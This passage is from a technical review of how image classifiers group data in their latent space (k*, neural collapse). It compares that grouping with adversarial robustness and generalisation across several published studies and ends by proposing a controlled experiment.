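| | 8/255 | 16.7% | 0.03 | 6.62 | 996 |

At every attack size, the standard network has a lower Γ′ and a higher mean k* than the robust network, even though it labels almost none of the attacked images correctly. At 2/255, the standard network has a Γ′ of 5.70 and an accuracy of zero, while the robust network has a Γ′ of 6.03 and labels half the images correctly. Choosing the network that groups attacked images better would therefore mean choosing the less accurate one.

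The standard network's accuracy can also differ greatly between random noise and an attack, even when its grouping is about equally good. With noise of strength 0.18, its Γ′ was 5.73 and its mean k* was 0.06, both almost the same as under the weakest attack, but its accuracy was 56.5%.

For example, suppose six cats lie at 0 to 5 on a line and six dogs at 20 to 25, and the network labels everything below 12.5 "cat". An attack moves every cat 20 steps up and every dog 20 steps down. The network now gets all twelve wrong. But the attacked cats are still next to each other and far from the attacked dogs, so every k* value is still 1.

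As with noisy photographs, k* compares the altered images only with each other, so it does not detect the move. If the neighbour lists also included the clean images, each attacked cat would have a clean dog as its nearest neighbour, and its k* would fall to the minimum. Comparing each network with its own clean result also helps. The weakest attack halved the standard network's mean k*, from 0.12 to 0.06, but lowered the robust network's only from 0.07 to 0.05.

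Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observed such jumps directly in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. They trained VGG and ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 until the training classes had collapsed, then attacked the training images using perturbations of up to 8/255 in L∞ norm. Random noise of similar strength hardly disturbed the collapsed classes, but the attack moved images away from their own class average and towards that of another class, which the researchers call "cluster leaping". When they grouped the attacked images by predicted label, each group's average pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean average for that class.

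Whether the images of a class stay together under attack depends on which classes the attack moves them into. In another test, Su and colleagues directed each class towards the next one, so that every image of class 1 was classified as class 2, and so on. Every attack succeeded, and the attacked classes kept well-separated directions, although each class was looser than before. An undirected attack can send cats to several wrong classes, where they mix with images from other classes. It also sends many more images to some wrong classes than to others. This probably explains why most ImageNet classes fragmented under attack while a few moved mostly intact.

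In the standard ResNet-50, cars became better grouped as the attack grew from 2/255 to 8/255, with their mean k* rising from 0.18 to 0.36 and their γ falling from 1.22 to −0.30. In the robust network, their mean k* fell from 0.26 to 0.10. The mean k* of airplanes dropped from 0.57 on clean photographs to 0.04 under the weakest attack in the standard network, but only from 0.40 to 0.33 in the robust one.

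A stronger attack may push most cars deeper into the same wrong class. The labels may also matter, because ImageNet has several classes for cars but only one for passenger planes. An attack that turns a convertible into a "sports car" causes an error but leaves the picture among other cars, while an attack on an airliner has to move it away from passenger planes altogether. The published results for attacked cars don't include accuracy, so they can't distinguish between these explanations, but a list of the labels that the network gives to the attacked cars would.

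### Neural collapse under adversarial training

Papyan and colleagues reported that resistance to attack tended to improve as neural collapse progressed. In Su and colleagues' experiments, however, fully collapsed standard networks still misclassified every image under a common attack. Collapse may increase the size of the change an attacker needs, but not by enough to protect against changes of 8/255.

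Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli proved in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) that ordinary training favours collapse in deep ResNets and transformers, not only in simplified models. The solutions with the lowest loss come closer to full collapse as the network gets deeper. That loss does not measure performance under attack, so there is no reason to expect these solutions to be robust.

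Su and colleagues also examined adversarially trained networks. In these, the clean and attacked versions of the training images collapsed towards the same class averages, so a classifier that picks the nearest class average could label the attacked training images correctly. The attacked images stayed somewhat more spread out than the clean ones.

TRADES, another training method, uses clean images and adds a penalty when an attack changes the network's output. By the end of training, the network fitted the training data just as well, but its collapse score was about ten times higher, meaning that images of the same class were clustered much less tightly. Su and colleagues conclude that robust classification does not require collapse.

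These results are all for training images. On test images, the robustly trained networks were even less collapsed than the standard ones, and robust accuracy was below 40%. The k* values of clean ImageNet test photographs also show looser groups after adversarial training. A network's training images can therefore form tight groups that survive attack while new images of the same classes remain scattered.

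In the standard networks, Su and colleagues classified attacked images by the nearest class average at an early layer and got about 40% right, while the final output got none right. The attacked images were also as tightly grouped as the clean ones at the early layers. The damage evidently builds up as an image passes through the network. Early layers aren't necessarily a safe defence, though, because this attack targeted the final output, and an attacker who knew an early layer was used for classification could target that layer instead.

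### Classes left out of training

The idea that grouping and robustness go together predates k*. Kotyan, Vargas and Matsuki (2019) tested it in *Representation Quality Of Neural Networks Links To Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, using classes a network had never seen. For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, they trained a network on the other nine, showed it images of the omitted class and recorded the probabilities it gave to the nine known classes. They argued that a network with general features should give similar probabilities to all images of an unknown animal. For example, a network trained on bears and zebras might classify every giant panda as mostly bear and partly zebra.

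Their first score is the spread of these descriptions:

DBM = √( (1/n) · Σ ‖zⱼ − G‖² )

Here zⱼ is the list of probabilities for image j, G is the average of these lists and n is the number of images. The name stands for "Davies–Bouldin metric", but unlike the Davies–Bouldin index, the score does not include the distance between classes. The second score, the amalgam metric, compares the total probabilities with those from a network that was trained on the missing class. The researchers treat lower values of both scores as better.

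Some defences lowered the spread. Label smoothing, which trains a network to be less certain, lowered it in all eight network designs, for instance from 0.64 to 0.50 in a ResNet. Thermometer encoding, which rewrites each pixel value as a string of zeros and ones, raised it in six of the eight.

The spread is an ambiguous measure because it depends on the network's confidence. Suppose a network trained only to recognise bears and zebras labels half the pandas as bears and half as zebras. The spread is 0.69 if its confidence is 99% each time, but 0.28 if its confidence is 70%, even though the labels are the same. A network that assigned equal probability to every known class for every image would have a perfect score of zero. Label smoothing may therefore improve the score just by reducing confidence.

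The researchers measured how much an attack had to change the images of each class, then correlated this amount with each score across the ten classes. They did this for five attacks on twelve combinations of network and dataset. The spread correlated negatively with the size of the change in all 60 cases, so classes with more consistent descriptions tended to need larger changes, as predicted. But with only ten classes per correlation, just 11 of the 60 were significant at the 5% level.

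The amalgam metric gave stronger correlations, 36 of them significant, but 55 of the 60 had the wrong sign: classes with higher, supposedly worse scores needed larger changes. The paper counts these correlations as support for its claim, although the two scores lead to opposite conclusions.

*Transferability of features for neural networks links to adversarial attacks and defences* (Kotyan, Matsuki and Vargas, 2022), a later version of the work, offers a reading that makes more sense of this. A high amalgam score means that a network learns features peculiar to a class when it trains on that class. Such features could plausibly make the class harder to attack, in which case a low score is not a sign of robustness. The paper added adversarial training to the defences and again concluded that several of them improve the scores. It left two harder cases to future work: leaving out several classes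 at once and using unknown classes from a different dataset.

These studies measure grouping in a network that never trained on the class and attack another network that did, which avoids the built-in link between grouping and errors. They support a modest connection between consistent treatment of new classes and resistance to attack, but the effect of confidence could also explain that connection.

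### How far an attack moves an image

Resistance to attack depends on how far an image lies from the decision boundary and how far an attack can move it. Neighbour ranks measure neither distance. If the six cats are again at 0 to 5 and the dogs are at 20 to 25, the boundary halfway between the groups is at 12.5, and an attack that moves each animal by 6 causes no errors. If the dogs are at 12 to 17 instead, the boundary is at 8.5, and the same attack makes the network mislabel three cats and three dogs. Before the attack, every k* value is 1 in both arrangements.

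*Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) describes networks trained one layer at a time, with direct control over how the classes are arranged. In a two-dimensional plot of the latent space, the clusters survived an attack, but the boundaries between them became crowded. Accuracy fell as the attack grew stronger. *CCAR* (2026) argues that ordinary neural collapse is the wrong arrangement for robustness because it spreads the information about each class over all dimensions. It proposes giving classes separate blocks of dimensions instead, with nearly empty regions that can absorb an attack.

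How far an attack moves an image is easier to measure than the image's distance to a boundary. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained 48 small networks on handwritten digits, 45 of them with one of three kinds of adversarial training. They measured displacement, the average distance between an image and its attacked version, relative to the typical distance between clean images. They also counted how often the ten clean images nearest to an attacked image included its own clean version.

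They report that the same defences can rank in opposite ways on accuracy and geometry. Networks trained against the ℓ∞ attack lost the least accuracy under that attack. But at the three largest attack sizes, these networks kept only 77%, 55% and 30% of attacked images near their clean versions, the lowest shares of the three defences.

The two rankings conflict mostly because of the choice of attack. At the same nominal size, the ℓ∞ attack is much weaker than FGSM, one of the other two attacks, because FGSM changes every pixel by the full amount. An undefended network lost 23.2 points of accuracy under FGSM and 5.5 under the ℓ∞ attack. Each defended network was tested on the attack it was trained on, so the ℓ∞ networks had an easier test. When all the networks were tested on FGSM at the largest size, the two rankings agreed.

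| Training | Accuracy lost under FGSM | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| standard | 85.6 points | 0.414 |
| against the ℓ∞ attack | 72.1 points | 0.300 |
| against FGSM | 32.6 points | 0.206 |

The two measures still differ in degree, because an image can move less and yet cross the boundary. Training against the ℓ∞ attack reduced movement 55% as much as training against FGSM did, but it reduced the loss of accuracy only 25% as much.

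Ismalej and colleagues take their main measurements in a three-dimensional reduction of the latent space. The reduction links each attacked image to its clean version, and this link could itself affect how close the two appear. They also report results for the original activations. They acknowledge that findings from small networks and simple attacks may not apply to larger networks.

A better-controlled comparison of grouping would keep the network architecture fixed. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) does this for a different property, how a latent space responds to small changes in the image. It compares ResNet-18 networks trained normally on CIFAR-10 with others trained by three robust methods, including TRADES. The responses clearly separated the normally trained networks from each robust group, while two of the robust methods were hard to tell apart. Computing k* for the same networks,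 on clean and attacked test images together, would show whether robust training changes grouping in a similarly consistent way. Comparing versions with equal clean accuracy would then show whether the change is related to robustness.

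## Whether changing the grouping changes generalisation

Testing whether grouping affects generalisation requires an experiment that changes the grouping on purpose, because trained models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to settle the question. The experiment has to change how a network groups images while keeping its design, data and amount of training the same. It then has to show that the network's performance changes, and that the new grouping caused the change rather than some other effect of the altered training.

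The hardest part is establishing that a change in grouping causes a change in generalisation. A training term that moves images in the latent space may also add label information or delay overfitting, and either could raise accuracy even if grouping had no effect.

### Moving misplaced points

Ho Thanh (2025), in *Improving Fine-Tuning with Latent Cluster Correction*, intervenes on the grouping directly. The method links each training image to its k nearest neighbours in the latent space and gives a link of length d the weight exp(−d²). It then divides this graph into communities, which are sets of points with strong links inside and weak links to the rest. The algorithm, called Louvain, starts with every point in its own community. It moves points into neighbouring communities as long as this raises the modularity,

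Q = (1/2m) · Σ (Aᵢⱼ − sᵢsⱼ/2m) · δᵢⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between points i and j, sᵢ is the total weight of the links at i, and m is the total weight of all links. δᵢⱼ is 1 if the two points share a community and 0 otherwise. The term sᵢsⱼ/2m is the weight expected between i and j if links were random, so Q is high when the links within communities have more total weight than expected by chance.

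Each community takes the most common label among its points, and any image in it with a different label counts as misplaced. For each misplaced image, the method finds the k nearest well-placed images of the same class and adds the image's distance from their average position to the training loss. This should raise purity but not homogeneity, because a class may still be split across several communities. Ho Thanh allows this deliberately. For example, ankle boots formed two groups in a plot of one network's latent space, and forcing them together might do harm.

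Ho Thanh took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on CIFAR-100, with and without the correction. ResNet-18 reached 78.51% without it and between 78.86% and 79.53% in the 12 settings with it. AlexNet, an older network, reached 71.49% without it. With it, AlexNet did worse in 10 of the 12 settings, and its best result was 71.72%. The paper reports no repeat runs. All 12 ResNet-18 gains are measured against the same baseline figure, so an unusually low baseline result would inflate them all.

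The results at k = 500 give another reason for doubt. By the paper's definition, the method can correct an image only if its class has at least k well-placed images. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so a class with a misplaced image has at most 499 well-placed ones, and the correction should never apply at k = 500. Yet the four ResNet-18 settings with k = 500 gained about 0.8 points on average, compared with 0.6 for the other eight. Either the code departs from the definition, or much of the gain is ordinary variation between runs. The paper also doesn't compare the number of misplaced images with and without the correction, so it is unclear whether the grouping improved. The experiments measure only ordinary accuracy.

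### Noisy images of new classes

A much larger gain comes from a task that combines label-preserving shift with class shift. The network receives clean, labelled images of some classes and an unlabelled pool of both these classes and new ones, and must sort the whole pool into classes. *Robust Generalized Category Discovery* (Wang, 2026) makes this harder by damaging a quarter of the pool without marking which images are affected. Its most detailed results are for CIFAR-100 with heavy random noise, 80 known classes and 20 new ones.

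Wang started from DINO, a vision transformer pretrained without labels. Only a quarter of the images were noisy, but in DINO's frozen features every noisy image of a new class had another noisy image as its nearest neighbour. The images had grouped by noise rather than content. SimGCD, an existing method designed for clean pools, sorted 50.7% of the pool correctly, while Wang's method, Robust-GCD, sorted 69.7%.

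Robust-GCD first estimates what kind of damage the pool contains by damaging labelled images in 90 ways and checking which result looks most like the suspect part of the pool. It then trains on damaged copies of the labelled images, which keep their labels. Later in training, it adds damaged copies of the new-class images that the network classifies most confidently, with their predicted labels. Another loss term pulls a damaged copy towards its clean original if the cosine similarity between them falls below 0.5.

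The grouping clearly changed. The nearest clean image belonged to the right class for 8% of the noisy new-class images under SimGCD and 57% under Robust-GCD. This measure shows whether the noisy images lie near clean ones of their own class, which k* computed on altered images alone does not. It is not a k* value, because it ignores noisy neighbours, which may still be closer.

The 19-point gain in accuracy may not have come through this regrouping. Weighting each part of the pool by its size shows where the gain came from.

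| Part of the pool | Share of pool | SimGCD | Robust-GCD | Points added to overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, known classes | 1/2 | 74.9% | 81.0% | 3.1 |
| Clean, new classes | 1/4 | 48.5% | 65.8% | 4.3 |
| Noisy, known classes | 1/6 | 2.6% | 58.5% | 9.3 |
| Noisy, new classes | 1/12 | 8.2% | 36.8% | 2.4 |

The noisy new-class images, whose neighbours Wang measured, account for only 2.4 of the 19 points. Noisy images of known classes account for almost four times as many.

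Most of the gain came from the labels rather than the extra noisy images. Adding damaged copies without their labels raised overall accuracy from 50.7% to 53.5%, while adding them with labels raised it to 67.7%. With labelled copies alone, accuracy on noisy new-class images fell to zero, apparently because the known classes attracted them. Adding the confidently classified images then raised it to 36.8%.

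A label on a noisy picture of a bear affects both the latent space and the classifier, so these results can't separate the two effects. The term that pulls copies towards their originals is a better test because it acts on positions without using labels. Adding it changed overall accuracy from 69.9% to 69.7% with noise and from 77.6% to 79.7% with zoom blur, and the effect was also mixed for two other kinds of blur. This is weak evidence against grouping, because almost every pair already met the threshold by the end of training, so the term had almost no further effect. Each figure also comes from a single run.

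A simple test would be to freeze the DINO features, in which the noisy images still cluster together, and train only a linear classifier on the labelled copies. If accuracy on noisy images of known classes then reached about 58.5%, the largest part of the gain would not require regrouping.

### Mixing classes on purpose

Frosst and colleagues found that loosening the grouping of classes slightly raised accuracy, though it should lower accuracy if tighter grouping helps. They trained image classifiers with an added term that encouraged a high soft nearest neighbour loss, meaning mixed classes, in every layer before the logits. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, average accuracy over 100 runs rose from 89.71% to 89.90%. Averages over four runs rose from 98.82% to 99.16% on handwritten digits and from 90.25% to 91.06% on pictures of clothing. They also ran an automatic search over the strength of the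 term, including values that would separate the classes instead. Over 64 training runs, the search settled on strong mixing.

The reward also reduced overfitting. On house numbers, networks trained with it began to overfit about 5,000 steps later than the others. The comparison networks had no protection against overfitting, such as dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Dropout might have produced the same gain without mixing any classes.

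The reward did not apply to the logits, where the network still had to separate the classes. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary accuracy doesn't require tight classes in the hidden layers, but it doesn't test grouping at the logits, where most published k* values come from.

The effect of adversarial training also depends on the layer. In a small network for handwritten digits, it raised the soft nearest neighbour loss from 1.39 to 2.21 in the first convolutional layer and from 0.75 to 1.97 in the second, but lowered it from 1.75 to 0.46 in the fully connected layer that follows. These figures come from one pair of networks, measured on 128 images. Frosst and colleagues do not claim that mixing classes makes a network robust.

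### Spreading a class out

Supervised contrastive learning pulls images with the same label together and pushes other images away. Its loss is lowest when each class has shrunk to a point. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, counteract this with a second term, which gives the total loss

L = (1 − α) · L_sup + α · L_within

L_within = −log [ exp(x·x′/τ) / Σ exp(x·x⁺/τ) ]

L_sup is the ordinary contrastive loss, x is an image's vector, x′ is the vector of an altered copy of the same image, and the sum runs over the vectors x⁺ of the other images in its class. The temperature τ sets how strongly close pairs count. L_within falls as an image's vector moves towards that of its copy and away from those of the other images in its class. The weight α controls how tightly each class is grouped. On CIFAR-10, the classes were collapsed at low α, spread out over a narrow middle range,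 and scattered evenly at high α.

The researchers tested transfer by training networks on coarse labels, freezing the networks and fitting linear probes to the finer classes. For CIFAR-10, the only coarse labels were "animal" and "vehicle". This is a mild class shift because the networks had trained on images of every fine class and lacked only the fine labels.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2 coarse labels | CIFAR-100, 20 coarse labels |
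|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive | 51.8% | 56.1% |
| Supervised contrastive with L_within | 77.1% | 58.7% |
| The same, with autoencoder features added | 79.1% | 65.0% |
| Contrastive without labels | 77.6% | 60.5% |

The spreading term helped on all five datasets, by 7.3 points on average. Chen and colleagues attribute the larger gain on CIFAR-10 to its two coarse labels, which make collapse easier. The autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input, helped further, but it adds new features as well as rearranging the existing ones.

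In the last row of the table, a network trained without labels, only to match images with their altered copies, did slightly better than the one trained with labels and the spreading term. The gain may come from the matching task, which rewards a network for keeping details that coarse labels ignore. The spread within a class would then be a side effect of keeping those details rather than the cause of the gain.

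Chen and colleagues themselves argue that spread is not enough. Suppose the class "animal" has cats at 0 and 1 on a line and dogs at 10 and 11. If the cat at 1 and the dog at 10 swap places, the class still occupies the same four points and has the same k* values, but no single threshold separates cats from dogs any more. They derive a bound on transfer error that grows with the average distance of images from their subclass centre, divided by their average distance from the class centre. For the cats, the swap raises this ratio from 0.5/5 = 0.1 to 5/5 = 1.

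A flexible enough network could reach the same loss with either arrangement, so something other than the loss must favour the useful one. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the altered copies. Performance fell by 35.4 points when the network was trained without them, but altered copies generally help networks for other reasons too.

In the same paper, Chen and colleagues used clusters to train for accuracy on the worst subgroup, as Sohoni and colleagues had done. On blond hair, accuracy on that subgroup was 66.1% with clusters from ordinary contrastive training, 89.4% with clusters from the modified training, and 88.9% with the true subgroup labels. The modified clusters still matched the true subgroups poorly, scoring 24.8 out of 100, compared with 19.4 for the ordinary clusters. Better recovery of the subgroups can hardly explain so large a gain in accuracy, and Chen and colleagues describe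 the two as correlated but not causally linked.

### Tightening classes against attack

Two defences from 2019 took the opposite approach and packed each class more tightly. *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) starts from the theory that robust learning needs more training images than ordinary learning. Collecting more images may be expensive, but a network can instead place the ones it has closer together in the latent space, so that each region contains enough of them. The usual loss doesn't encourage this because it depends only on differences between logits, and it can keep falling as points move outwards. The paper replaces it with the squared distance between an image's point in the latent space and a fixed centre for its class, with the centres spaced as far apart as possible.

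Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network with the usual loss plus a term, applied at several layers, that pulls images towards a learned centre for their class and away from the other centres. Without adversarial training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a strong attack of size 0.03 (about 8/255) rose from 0.01% to 27.2%, while clean accuracy stayed near 90%. The defended network also had extra branches and 300 more passes through the training data, so tighter classes were not the only difference.

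Most of these gains disappeared under a stronger test. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, retested both defences on CIFAR-10 with L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy reported | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues | 89.2% | 32.3% | 0.3% |
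| Pang and colleagues | 93.5% | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Pang and colleagues, second network | 80.9% | 55.0% | 43.5% |
| Standard adversarial training | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% |

The second network from Pang and colleagues probably also trained on attacked images. It kept most of its robustness, but it did no better than standard adversarial training and had lower accuracy on clean images.

Most attacks follow the slope of the loss to find a harmful change. One such attack, using the ordinary classification loss, left the first network from Pang and colleagues with 89.5% accuracy, but a closely related attack with a different loss reduced it to zero. The defence had apparently made the slope uninformative without removing the harmful changes. The defence from Mustafa and colleagues failed even though it had passed their checks for this problem. For example, they confirmed that attacks with full knowledge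 of the network did more damage than attacks without it, and they tried an attack aimed at their own loss term.

AutoAttack also lowered the published figures for many other kinds of defence, by more than ten points in 13 of 49 cases, so the failure of these two defences doesn't show that grouping classes tightly is harmful. But without adversarial training they had almost no robust accuracy, so there is no gain to attribute to the grouping.

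### A decisive experiment

None of these studies computed k*, and each changed something besides the grouping. A better experiment would train one architecture, such as a ResNet-18, on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and hold out the other 20. All versions would use the same images, augmentations and number of training steps, and would differ only in a soft nearest neighbour loss term at the layer that feeds the classifier. This term would tighten classes in some versions, mix them in others, and have zero weight in the baseline. Control versions would use the same term with shuffled labels, which should keep much of its effect on overfitting but remove its information about the real classes.

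The versions need equal accuracy on clean test images, because otherwise errors alone would create a correlation between grouping and performance. Researchers could use pilot runs to find strengths of the term at which average accuracy differs by less than half a percentage point. The main experiment should then keep every run, since discarding those that miss this target would select networks by their results.

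The researchers would first compute k* on clean test images of the 80 training classes, with the same number of images per class, and publish a forecast for each network. They should report the mean, standard deviation and skewness. After publishing the forecasts, they would measure accuracy on images of the 80 classes with types of damage absent from training (noise, blur and repainting), and the accuracy of a linear probe on the 20 new classes.

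Stronger grouping could easily help on the altered images and hurt on the new classes. If grouping protects against label-preserving shift, networks with a higher mean k* should lose less accuracy on the altered images, and the shuffled-label controls should show no such benefit. Earlier work on tightly packed training classes suggests that the same networks may do worse on the new classes, so averaging the two scores could hide both effects.

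Even a clear difference would not show that the grouping caused it, because the term might work in some other way. A second intervention would help, such as Chen and colleagues' spreading term, tuned to produce the same mean k* as one of the mixed versions. If the grouping measured by k* is what matters, the two sets of networks should perform alike. If they don't, k* does not capture whatever causes the difference. NC1 had this problem when Harun and colleagues changed the training objective and transfer worsened sharply at nearly the same level of collapse.

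Smaller effects take more runs to detect. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, six runs per version would usually be enough to detect a difference of half a point. An effect as small as the one Frosst and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 would take about 40 runs per version.
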